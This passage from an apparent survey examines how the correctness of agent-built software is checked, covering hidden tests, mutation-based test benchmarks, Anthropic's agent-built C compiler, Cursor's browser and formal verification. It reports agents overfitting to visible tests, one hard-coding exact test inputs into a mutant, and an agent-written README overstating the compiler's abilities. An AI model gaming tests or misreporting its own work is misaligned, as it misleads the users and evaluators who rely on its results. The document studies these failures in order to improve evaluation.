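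Hidden tests expose such a program because it has no answers for the other 34 inputs. They also expose less deliberate overfitting, in which an agent fixes each visible failure with a special case without finding the general rule. If gotree's share of hidden tests matches the benchmark's average of 34%, about 680 of its 2,001 tests are hidden. A program that gave the right output on 99% of unseen inputs would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 680 independent tests. Passing all of them is therefore strong evidence that the program does more than repeat the examples.

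Hidden tests are less useful when they closely resemble the visible ones. If every test uses expenses from 2026, an expense tracker that ignores the year passes them all, even though the agent hasn't cheated or overfitted to particular answers. To find such a fault, evaluators need hidden tests that cover different kinds of situations, not just different numbers.

The same applies to agents that write their own comparisons with the original program. On ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 22.6% of its steps running or inspecting the original, and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 34.1%. Each of those steps could have revealed a difference only for the input the agent chose to try.

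## Whether agents can write the tests themselves (TestSuiteBench)

ProgramBench and MirrorCode let agents check their work against a program that already exists. New software has no original to compare with and no maintainers' test suite, so its tests have to come from the specification. If the builder also writes the tests, a high pass rate may be weak evidence that the software is correct, as E2EDevBench's results suggest.

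*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents write tests, separately from how well they build programs. An agent receives the specification of a command-line program and must write a complete test suite for it, with no program to run the tests on. The evaluators run the suite on the correct program and on mutants, which are copies with one deliberate fault each. The benchmark covers 165 of ProgramBench's open-source applications, with an average of 74 mutants per application. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

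### Breaking one requirement at a time

Mutation testing tools usually make mutants by mechanical edits, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Such an edit may violate nothing in the specification, or it may break half the program. Egashira and colleagues instead base their mutants on the requirements.

First, an agent writes a specification that describes every behaviour the reference tests check. For each section, the team then selects up to six reference tests, preferring those that concern few other sections. For each target test, an agent edits a copy of the original source code so that it still compiles but breaks the section's rule and fails the test. For example, if the target test records expenses in March 2025 and March 2026, the agent might remove the year from the comparison in `total`.

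The team keeps the three best mutants per section, and an agent revises those that fail unrelated tests. The team discards any mutant that its target test doesn't detect or that fails more than 20% of the other tests. These steps raised the share of mutants that exactly one reference test detects from 32.4% to 73.0%. The high share is therefore a result of selection and repair, and doesn't show how faults normally behave. It makes the benchmark demanding, because any suite would catch a mutant that crashes on its first line, but a mutant that fails one test out of 679 (the median) goes undetected unless the suite checks that particular behaviour.

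Narrow mutants can also be unfair. In one trial, an agent changed a tool that manages host names so that it failed only on `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`, the exact names in the target test, which no tester could be expected to try. When its instructions ruled out such tricks, the agent produced a mutant that kept only the first of any three names. The team also searched the finished mutants for hard-coded values and removed those it found.

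### Validity rate and mutation score

The validity rate is the share of the agent's tests that pass on the correct program. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one valid test detects. Suppose an agent writes five tests for the expense tracker:

1. Add an expense, reopen the program and check that `list` shows it.
2. Add expenses in March and April, and check that a list for March leaves out April.
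3. Add expenses in March and April 2026, and check the March total.
4. Add one expense, run `export` and check that the file contains it.
5. Check that `total` prints "No expenses" for an empty month.

The correct tracker prints 0.00 for an empty month, so test 5 fails on it. The other four tests pass, so the validity rate is 80%. The evaluators have five mutants.

| Mutant | What happens | Detected |
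|---|---|---|
| `add` loses expenses when the program closes | Test 1 fails | Yes |
| `list` ignores the end date | Test 2 fails | Yes |
| `total` ignores the year | Test 3 uses only 2026 | No |
| `export` writes only the first expense | Test 4 exports only one | No |
| `total` prints nothing for an empty month | Only the invalid test 5 tries this | No |

The mutation score is two out of five, or 40%. Counting test 5 would have raised it to 100%, because that test fails on all five mutants, but it also fails on the correct tracker. Egashira and colleagues also run each suite three times on the correct program and discard tests whose results vary.

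### Valid tests that miss faults

Six agents wrote a test suite for each application, with no internet access and a six-hour limit. The agents were told that mutation testing would follow. In a separate task, the same agents built each application from the same specification.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost per suite | Minutes per suite |
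|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4 |

The stronger agents seldom wrote a test that contradicted the correct program, but even the best suites missed almost half of the mutants. One mutant is a copy of ast-grep, a tool that searches source code for patterns. Under the specification, its `run` command accepts several paths, but the mutant ignores the second. Claude Opus 5's test supplies two files and checks both, so the mutant fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplies only one file, so the mutant passes. Egashira and colleagues report that suites commonly test the core function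 but leave out combinations of inputs.

Sometimes a test uses the right input but checks the output too weakly. Another ast-grep mutant produces a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for one for Elvish, a different shell. Claude Opus 5's test asked for the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

Combining test suites from different models helps only a little. Claude Opus 5's suites alone detected 54% of the benchmark's 12,130 mutants, and adding those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 59%. If the three models' suites had missed mutants independently, all three would have missed only about 18%, but all three actually missed 41%. Some mutants are harder to detect, and the models tend to miss the same ones.

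### Whether size, effort or information would help

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites had about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites, while Claude Opus 5's had only 9% fewer. Small suites may explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Because most mutants fail only one reference test, a random fifth of the reference tests would detect between 24% and 42% of all mutants, depending on how many tests the other mutants fail. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.7% with about that many tests, roughly as well as the same number of reference tests would do.

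The number of tests Claude Opus 5 wrote can't explain its score. A random 91% of the reference tests would detect about 93% of the mutants, but Claude Opus 5's tests detected 55.5%. Many of them must have checked behaviour that other tests already covered or that no mutant breaks. Both estimates are rough, because one test can contain one check and another twenty, and because the team built the mutants around the reference tests.

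Mutation scores also tended to be lower for specifications with more sections. The correlation was weak for Claude Opus 5 (-0.16) and stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol (-0.42). More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 31.3% at its low setting to 46.5% at its highest, but it also raised the cost per suite from $0.45 to $2.40.

Access to the correct program barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score, from 37.7% to 38.1%, though its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%. As on ProgramBench, the agent still has to think of the inputs to try, such as two files instead of one.

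Some agents built their own version of the program to have something to test. Claude Opus 5 did this for 149 of the 165 applications, and for 33 it also tried making mutants. That may have contributed to its first place, but it is also the most expensive of the six agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made only four programs and no mutants, and still beat DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made 58 programs and four sets of mutants. Testing whether building a program helps would require running the same model with and without doing so.

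### Repairing the specifications in rounds

A vague specification would make the scores meaningless, because an agent can't test a rule it hasn't been given. Egashira and colleagues therefore revised their draft specifications in rounds. In each round, one agent built the program from the draft and another wrote a test suite. The team ran the new program on the reference tests, and the new suite on the correct program and the mutants. For every failure, another agent decided whether the draft or the agent's work was to blame. It could blame the draft only if the most natural reading of it would not lead to the right behaviour. A separate agent then corrected contradictions in the draft and added missing details.

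The rounds ended when the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests. By then the validity rate had risen a good deal, but the mutation score was still low. Together with the experiment that supplied the correct program, this is fairly strong evidence that unclear wording in the specification isn't the main reason the tests missed mutants.

In a final manual check, the team found a loophole in twenty specifications, which quoted a crash message containing a source line number. An edit elsewhere in the file can change that number, so a single test of the message would have detected every mutant of the program. The team removed the line numbers.

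Ordinary documentation is much less complete than the repaired specifications. For 30 applications with extensive manuals, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a second suite from the developers' own documentation. Its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, its validity rate fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and it wrote 40% fewer tests. The comparison favours the repaired specifications, because every mutant breaks a rule stated in them that the manual may not mention. But the drop in validity doesn't depend on the mutants, and about a quarter of the tests written from the manuals were wrong about the program.

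This is a problem for anyone commissioning new software, because the repairs relied on the reference tests and the correct program to settle what each unclear sentence meant. Without them, a person has to decide, though agents can help find the questions. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) deliberately left five points open in the specification of a small service. One was how to ignore capitalization outside the basic Latin alphabet. A separate agent that saw only the specification raised this point in four of five runs, while the agent that built the service never raised it.

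### Do agents build software they cannot verify?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The claim that agents can build the software is generous, since even GPT-6 Astra's programs failed about 7% of the reference tests on average, and they were built from a specification that was derived from those tests and spells out every graded behaviour.

The two scores aren't on the same scale either. The pass rate includes both easy and hard tests, while the team chose the mutants because few tests detect them. Building can also be easier than testing. A programmer who writes an ordinary loop over the paths handles the second path automatically, but a tester has to think of checking it. And each agent wrote its suite once, without being told which mutants it had missed, whereas a development team can add tests for years.

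The study doesn't report whether each agent's test suite finds the real faults in the program that the same agent built, which would be a more direct check.

Sion and April found a much smaller gap with simpler software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three services five times, with ten requirements per service, and all 15 programs passed every hidden test. Its own tests detected 85.1% of 46 faults that the researchers or other models had planted in correct versions. In one service, for instance, the builder's code correctly recognised a repeated payment request from the same user even in a new session, but its tests never checked this. A fresh copy of the same model, without the builder's conversation, detected 90.6% from the specification alone and 95.4% after it had also seen the code and some faulty versions that its tests had missed. GPT-5.5 in the same role detected 85.1%, the same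 as the builder, though it may be the weaker model.

Planted faults may not resemble the faults that agents make, but some evidence suggests they are good enough for comparing models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Models with higher mutation scores also detected more of the real bugs (a correlation of 0.86), provided they had written the tests from the corrected code. Among suites by a single model, the correlation was weak. A mutation score is therefore more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether to trust a particular suite.

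Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults that five models had made in short programming tasks, and assembled test suites with the highest mutation score that a large pool of generated tests allowed. These suites made the faulty code give a wrong result in about a third of cases, but a test failed for only 1% to 2% of the faults, because the tests accepted the other wrong results.

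That second figure mostly reflects how the models wrote the tests. They could see the faulty code and tended to record its output as correct. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests detected about 14% of faults when the model had just written the faulty code, and 25% when it saw only the task description. In TestSuiteBench, agents write tests without first writing the code, so an agent that builds the software and then tests it may do worse.

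Agents don't always write tests to check their work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents fixing bugs on SWE-bench Verified. The agents' test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. The researchers also changed the instructions to encourage or discourage new test files, a kind of experiment missing from Vibe Code Bench's browser-testing data. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model. However, the repositories already had tests, so the agents had less need to write their own.

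### Requirements from real projects

The specifications in TestSuiteBench are unusually clear. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements that developers wrote for eight open-source projects. Each requirement describes a starting state, an action and an expected result, and comes with the developers' own test. The agent receives the requirement, the names of the relevant functions and the project's files, except for the existing tests and the code that implements the behaviour.

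Eight combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort attempted 2,051 requirements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex wrote a test that passed on the real program for 82.8% of the requirements, but the test also detected every mutant that the developers' test detects for only 33.8%. This standard is strict, since the model's passing tests detected 91% of those mutants on average. If detecting 95% of the mutants is enough, the success rate rises only to 53.9%.

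When a test didn't pass, the agent had often called functions that don't exist in the project, or called real ones in invalid ways. Two weaker setups delivered no test in more than half of their attempts.

Qi and colleagues also examined 200 tests that passed but missed mutants. Nearly all of them fell short on something the requirement didn't specify, most often the starting state. In python-docx, a library for Word documents, the developers' tests often open a prepared file. Agents' tests that did the same detected all the required mutants 81.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for tests that built the document themselves. In other cases, the requirement listed a few fields of a response, but the developers' test compared the whole response. Some tests contained fallbacks that let a step pass whatever the program did.

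The missing information matters far more here than in TestSuiteBench, but in 120 of the 200 cases it was in files the agent could read. Weak checks were also common. Of the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tests that missed mutants, 77.9% ran at least one of the faulty lines and still passed. Not every miss is a mistake, because a test that builds its own document may be a fair reading of the requirement.

When one of the researchers reworded 17 requirements to state what the developers' tests check, GPT-6 Luna went from 2 complete tests to 14. Because the researcher already knew what those tests check, the result confirms that the original requirements lacked information, but not that an agent could have supplied it. A general instruction to set up tests with the project's own files and helper functions raised the success rates of three models by 6 to 15 percentage points.

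Writing several tests and keeping the best one also helps somewhat. The best of three tests by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met the standard for 44.8% of a sample of requirements, compared with 36.2% for a single attempt. But the evaluators picked the best test by running all three on the mutants, which an agent testing new software doesn't have.

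## Large projects outside benchmarks (Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's browser)

Evaluators rarely revisit a benchmark project after scoring it. In early 2026, Anthropic released a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a web browser. Agents had built both of these large projects, and outsiders then tried them on inputs the builders hadn't chosen.

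### Sixteen agents and a collection of old tests

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux kernel. His brief specification required a compiler written from scratch that was compatible with GCC (a widely used open-source compiler), optimised the programs it produced, supported several types of processor and could compile the Linux kernel. Each agent worked in its own container without internet access and picked a new task whenever it finished one. No agent directed the others. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

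Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the working environment, because agents with a flawed test would solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change. To save time, agents could run a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell when its own change had broken something.

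This worked well while the tests were independent, since each agent could take a different failure. The Linux kernel is one large program, however, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same fault and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel didn't work, the new compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files, and the script could narrow the search by switching some of those files back to GCC. This let each agent look for faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled two particular files, so the search also had to cover pairs.

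A working kernel doesn't show that every file was compiled correctly, because a test of the kernel runs only part of its code. The method locates faults that someone has already noticed.

### What the builders reported

According to Carlini, the finished compiler could build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on three types of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and could compile large programs such as the PostgreSQL and SQLite databases. The project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, adds that, when built with the compiler, PostgreSQL passed all 237 of its regression tests and FFmpeg passed 7,331 tests of its own.

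The agents also wrote the README, except for one paragraph in which a human warns that the documentation may contain false claims and that nobody has validated the code for correctness. For example, the README calls the compiler a drop-in replacement for GCC, but Carlini writes that it isn't one yet. The PostgreSQL and FFmpeg results are therefore an agent's report on its own work, though anyone with the source code can try to reproduce them.

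Carlini lists other limits. The compiled programs run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are all switched off. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this step has to fit into 32 KB. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 KB, so the build uses GCC instead. The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into an executable file, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke something else.

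The README also shows a fault that tests could easily miss. C programmers mark a variable as `_Atomic` so that several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) can change it safely. The compiler accepts `_Atomic` but treats the variable as an ordinary one. A program that counts visitors with such a variable might miscount only when two arrive at almost the same instant, so it could pass its tests for a long time.

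### The first outside tests

Users quickly found that the README's "Hello world" example didn't compile on fresh installations of two common Linux systems, because the compiler looked for standard files in the wrong place.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes a longer test in which the new compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 unresolved references and produced no kernel. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini, whose demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. The tester used GCC only for the 16-bit code and for files already written in assembly language, so the agents' own assembler may have caused the linker errors.

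The same tester built SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations on each build. The results matched, but the run took 10.3 seconds on the build from GCC without optimisation and 2 hours and 6 minutes on the build from Anthropic's compiler. The table shows five of the operations.

| Operation | GCC | New compiler | Slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 times |
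| Group rows and sort the groups | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 times |
| Count matching rows in two tables | 0.003 s | 1.06 s | 354 times |
| Join two tables and group the result | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 times |
| Find rows with no match in another table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 times |

The last operation accounts for about 98% of the two hours. The tester blames poor use of the processor's registers and cache, which makes each step perhaps 12 times slower, and argues that this compounds over a billion steps. But if each step takes 12 times as long, the total also takes only 12 times as long. GCC's version also couldn't have carried out a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. The two versions of SQLite must therefore have done very different amounts of work. One possible cause is that the compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that chooses a search method, which would make the search extremely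 slow but leave the answers correct. The tester didn't check for this, and comparing query results can't reveal it.

Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is written as satire but contains real measurements. It reports on eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for measuring processor speed. One of them, a version of GCC, crashed every time on an Arm processor and finished only some of its runs on x86.

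Compilers must also detect invalid programs. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a specialist who has built commercial compilers, found that Anthropic's compiler handled many rare features of C correctly. But it accepted programs that a C compiler has to flag, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole records or declare the same name twice in the same scope. The specialist attributes this to the model's training on source code that compiles, which rarely contains such errors. The choice of tests may be just as important a cause, since a suite of valid programs can't show that a compiler accepts invalid ones.

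Shape of Code also examined compiled programs and found that an optimisation in the compiler's source code, meant to avoid repeating the same calculation, had no effect on them. A traceability record like TraceDev's would list this optimisation as implemented.

### Testing with random programs

Users notice at once when a compiler crashes. But a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces wrong code, can go unnoticed until the finished software fails in use, as *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) points out. Researchers look for miscompilations with tools that write random valid programs. One such tool, Csmith, relies on differential testing against a second compiler, while another, YARPGen, predicts each program's output as it writes the program.

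Someone ran both tools on the new compiler and reported that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group created the tools, then investigated the failures. Random programs are long and hard to read, so he used another tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines. One of the shortened programs does little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the whole part of the result, which should be 1,119,164,001. The number being divided fits into 32 bits if it is unsigned (never negative), but not if it is signed. One of the faults Regehr found was an optimisation that ignored this difference when dividing.

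Regehr gave each shortened program to a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, and asked it to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, he ran about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight without finding a miscompilation, followed by about 200,000 from Csmith with the same result. If a tool's programs are independent, 200,000 successes imply with 95% confidence that the compiler fails on fewer than about 1 in 67,000 of the programs that tool generates.

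Ten of the 11 faults concerned the size or sign of whole numbers. Regehr describes them as mistakes a programmer would make without reading the C standard carefully, and doesn't recall ever finding one like them in GCC. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown faults in established compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. But according to Regehr, most faults that random testing finds in such compilers are in complicated optimisations, which this compiler hardly performs.

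### How a 99% pass rate and wrong output fit together

The 99% and the 14 failures in 101 don't conflict, because they describe different samples. A random program contains many calculations, and one wrong calculation can make its output wrong. If the compiler mistranslated one calculation in 1,000 and each program had 150 calculations, about 14% of the programs would be wrong. A short test of one feature would rarely trigger the fault.

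The agents had also worked on the compiler until it passed those suites. Carlini doesn't mention keeping any tests hidden from them, which Epoch AI did for MirrorCode, so the 99% pass rate comes from tests that guided the work. Large programs like PostgreSQL are a more independent check, but the agents also used several of these as targets, and a compiler fault shows up only if it affects a result.

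Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, goes further in *The Claude C Compiler*. He thinks several design choices show that the agents were aiming to pass tests, so the compiler won't generalise well beyond its test suite. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler would work only in its original test environment. His results count against the strongest version of that view, since a compiler tailored to particular tests would be unlikely to handle 400,000 unfamiliar programs after 11 small repairs. However, these results apply only to the part of C that the two tools generate. Lattner's criticism better fits the compiler's problems with invalid programs and missing standard files.

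Random testing also misses some faults. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a tool stops finding faults because it can't generate the programs that would expose the remaining ones. Csmith had apparently stopped finding faults in GCC and LLVM (the compiler system that includes Clang) when other methods found many more. Regehr likewise expects that his repaired version still contains faults that neither tool can find.

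### A browser that outsiders couldn't build

Lin announced Cursor's browser, FastRender, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* on 14 January 2026. He reported that hundreds of agents had worked on it for close to a week, writing over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The post linked to the source code and showed the browser on screen, but gave no test results. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", in a post that got more than 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

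Two days later, a pseudonymous developer tried to build it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the build stopped with 34 errors. The project's automatic checks were failing, none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly, and Cursor hadn't identified any version that did.

The developer suspected that the browser had never compiled, but 100 versions are weak evidence for that. At their peak, Cursor's agents saved about 1,000 versions an hour, so 100 could cover as little as six minutes of work. The evidence does show that an outsider who followed the link couldn't check what the post showed.

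Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he had used them to get a browser window working by 19 January. Google's home page was legible, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He took these errors as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine. His test shows that the updated version ran, but it doesn't establish which earlier versions ran.

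### What the agents wrote and what they borrowed

In an interview, Lin explained how the agents checked their work. According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the repository included the official web standards, the Rust compiler caught some errors, and the agents compared screenshots with a reference image. In the demonstration, pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript, which most interactive pages need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building support for it.

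The agents also chose most of the outside libraries themselves. Skia draws graphics and HarfBuzz arranges the characters in a line of text. Two other libraries are harder to reconcile with the description of the browser as built "from scratch". Taffy calculates two common kinds of page layout, and QuickJS is an existing JavaScript engine that one agent added to avoid waiting for the engine other agents were writing. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a correct page's appearance whether the agents' own code arranged it.

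Cursor responded to the criticism in a second post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, in which Lin writes that the company never meant the browser for outside use and expected imperfections. When the system required every change to be error-free, one small mistake could halt hundreds of agents. Cursor therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors, and Lin now suggests keeping a separate version that agents regularly repair before release. Tolerating errors is reasonable in an experiment, but outsiders needed that separate working version in January. Lin attributes the borrowed libraries to instructions that didn't rule them out, and says a later run with explicit rules corrected this.

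### Why a million lines prove little

Published figures for the browser's size range from "over 1 million" lines in Lin's first post to about 1.6 million in one of Willison's posts. R&D World quotes Jordan Topoleski of Cursor, who put it at 1.3 million lines in six days and said there were "a lot of bugs at the end". These counts don't measure how much of the web the browser can display. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, says that two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each.

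The developer who had failed to build FastRender then made a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it took three days and 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of his figure for FastRender. The new browser displays ordinary web pages and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system for images and text. FastRender may well support more features, but nobody has run both browsers on the same tests. A screenshot can't show what FastRender's other 1.5 million lines contribute, because 20,000 lines were enough to produce a convincing one.

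### What a stronger claim would need

The compiler's builders had decades of tests and a trusted program that gave the right result for almost any input. Browser developers have similar resources, including public conformance tests that check individual features of the web standards. Willison had predicted that such tests would make it much easier for AI to build a browser. But neither of Lin's posts reports FastRender's score on them, so readers had to judge it mostly by its appearance. It is also harder to compare two browsers exactly than two compiled programs, because two correct browsers can draw the same letter with slightly different pixels.

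Cursor would have to do three things to support a stronger claim: name one version that builds on a clean machine, publish that version's conformance results by feature, including the failures, and state which features depend on borrowed code. Anthropic's compiler needs less additional evidence. An independent tester could rerun the test suites on one specific version, for every type of processor it supports, and add tests for invalid programs and for variables shared between threads. Shape of Code mentions a free collection of tests for the 80 clauses of the C standard that define what a compiler must flag.

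*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes a more systematic test of a later compiler, Axon, which a coding agent wrote under human supervision for a much simpler language than C. Axon's central parts have machine-checked proofs. If an optimisation changes a program without a valid justification, a proven checker rejects the change and the compiler continues without it, so a faulty optimisation makes the program slower but not wrong.

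Other parts of Axon have no such proof, including the code that reads source files and the model of what each processor instruction does. To test the model, Rinard's system generates random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions, runs each sequence in the model and on a real processor, and compares the results.

During development, the agent had checked Axon on only a small set of benchmark programs. Most of the random inputs then exposed a defect or a rejected optimisation, but after an agent made a few repairs, new random inputs exposed none. Rinard concludes that the original agent had left isolated mistakes and hadn't tailored the compiler to its benchmarks. Regehr's results suggest much the same about Anthropic's compiler. A coding agent also wrote Rinard's test generators, so the clean results cover only the kinds of input that the agent built them to produce.

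## Proofs in place of tests (vericoding benchmarks and AI-written verified programs)

Axon's random tests covered a sample of the inputs a compiler might receive, while the proofs of its central parts covered all of them. Formal verification aims to cover every input to a whole program. Someone writes a formal specification, a description of the required behaviour in a language precise enough for a computer to process. A person or an agent then proves that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker examines every step. A proof about the expense tracker's `total` command covers every set of expenses that the specification allows, whereas a test covers one. The checker serves as the oracle, and it rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it.

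Most recent work with AI uses three languages. Dafny is a programming language in which specifications are written alongside the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Verus adds similar checks to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The author writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

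### A useless program with a valid proof

Suppose a user writes a Dafny specification for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. The specification is the line that begins with `ensures`, which requires that no element of the result `b` is larger than a later one.

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
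}
```

This function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the function as correct for every input. One test, such as sorting 3, 1, 2, would have exposed the error.

The missing condition is that the result must contain the same elements as the input, which is also easy to misstate. If the user requires only that both lists have the same length, a list of zeros passes. If the user also requires the same numbers to appear in both, the function can still turn 1, 2, 2 into 1, 1, 2. The line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` rules out both results, because a multiset records how often each element occurs.

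The same can happen with requirement 4 of the expense tracker. If its formal version defines a month's total as the sum of all expenses with that month number, an agent can prove that the faulty `total`, which ignores the year, is correct.

### Vericoding in 2025 and since

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing both code and proof from a given formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, drawn from older benchmarks, programming problems and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Most tasks require a single function, and solutions are typically under 100 lines. Nine models had five attempts at each task, or ten on one difficult set, and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

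| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 27% |

The success rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean rates also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The tasks also differ somewhat between the three languages, so the rates in the table aren't directly comparable. *AlgoVeri* specifies the same 77 algorithms in all three languages and finds the same ranking, with success rates of 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Dafny's solver finds much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to write it.

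Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require.

Success rates in Lean are no longer low. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from the benchmark, working as an agent that could make up to 50 model calls per task and search Lean's mathematical library. When Yao repeated the 2025 procedure with newer models that did not use extended reasoning, the leading American models scored about the same as before. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from letting a model work as an agent, with more feedback from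 the checker.

AI provers still do worse on harder code. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs many copies of a Claude model in parallel. It proved or disproved the statements in all 189 tasks of VERINA, an older Lean benchmark. The team then had agents write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated the code into Lean and generated statements about it. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. Proofs about real Rust code must also show, for example, that no number grows too large for its 32 bits. Even a perfect prover might not reach 100%, because the team deliberately generated some false statements.

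### From zlib to a JavaScript engine

These tasks are small, but agents have also written much larger programs with proofs. An early example is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. According to Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026, in *Lean*), a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs converted the library, passed its test suite and then proved the result correct.

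The main theorem concerns a round trip. For any data *d* smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes and any compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

No test suite could establish this, but two functions that just copy their input would also satisfy the equation. Evidence that the program compresses data, and in zlib's format, has to come from other theorems and from the tests.

*When AI writes the software, who verifies it?* (2026) credits the experiment to Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and describes the human guidance as "minimal". That description is too vague to show how much of the work depended on an expert.

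A security researcher later had a Claude agent attack the program, after removing the theorems so that the agent wouldn't know about them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that about 106 million runs on generated inputs found no memory errors in the verified code, but revealed two faults outside it. In one, a 156-byte file that claimed to contain exabytes of data made the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs, run out of memory.

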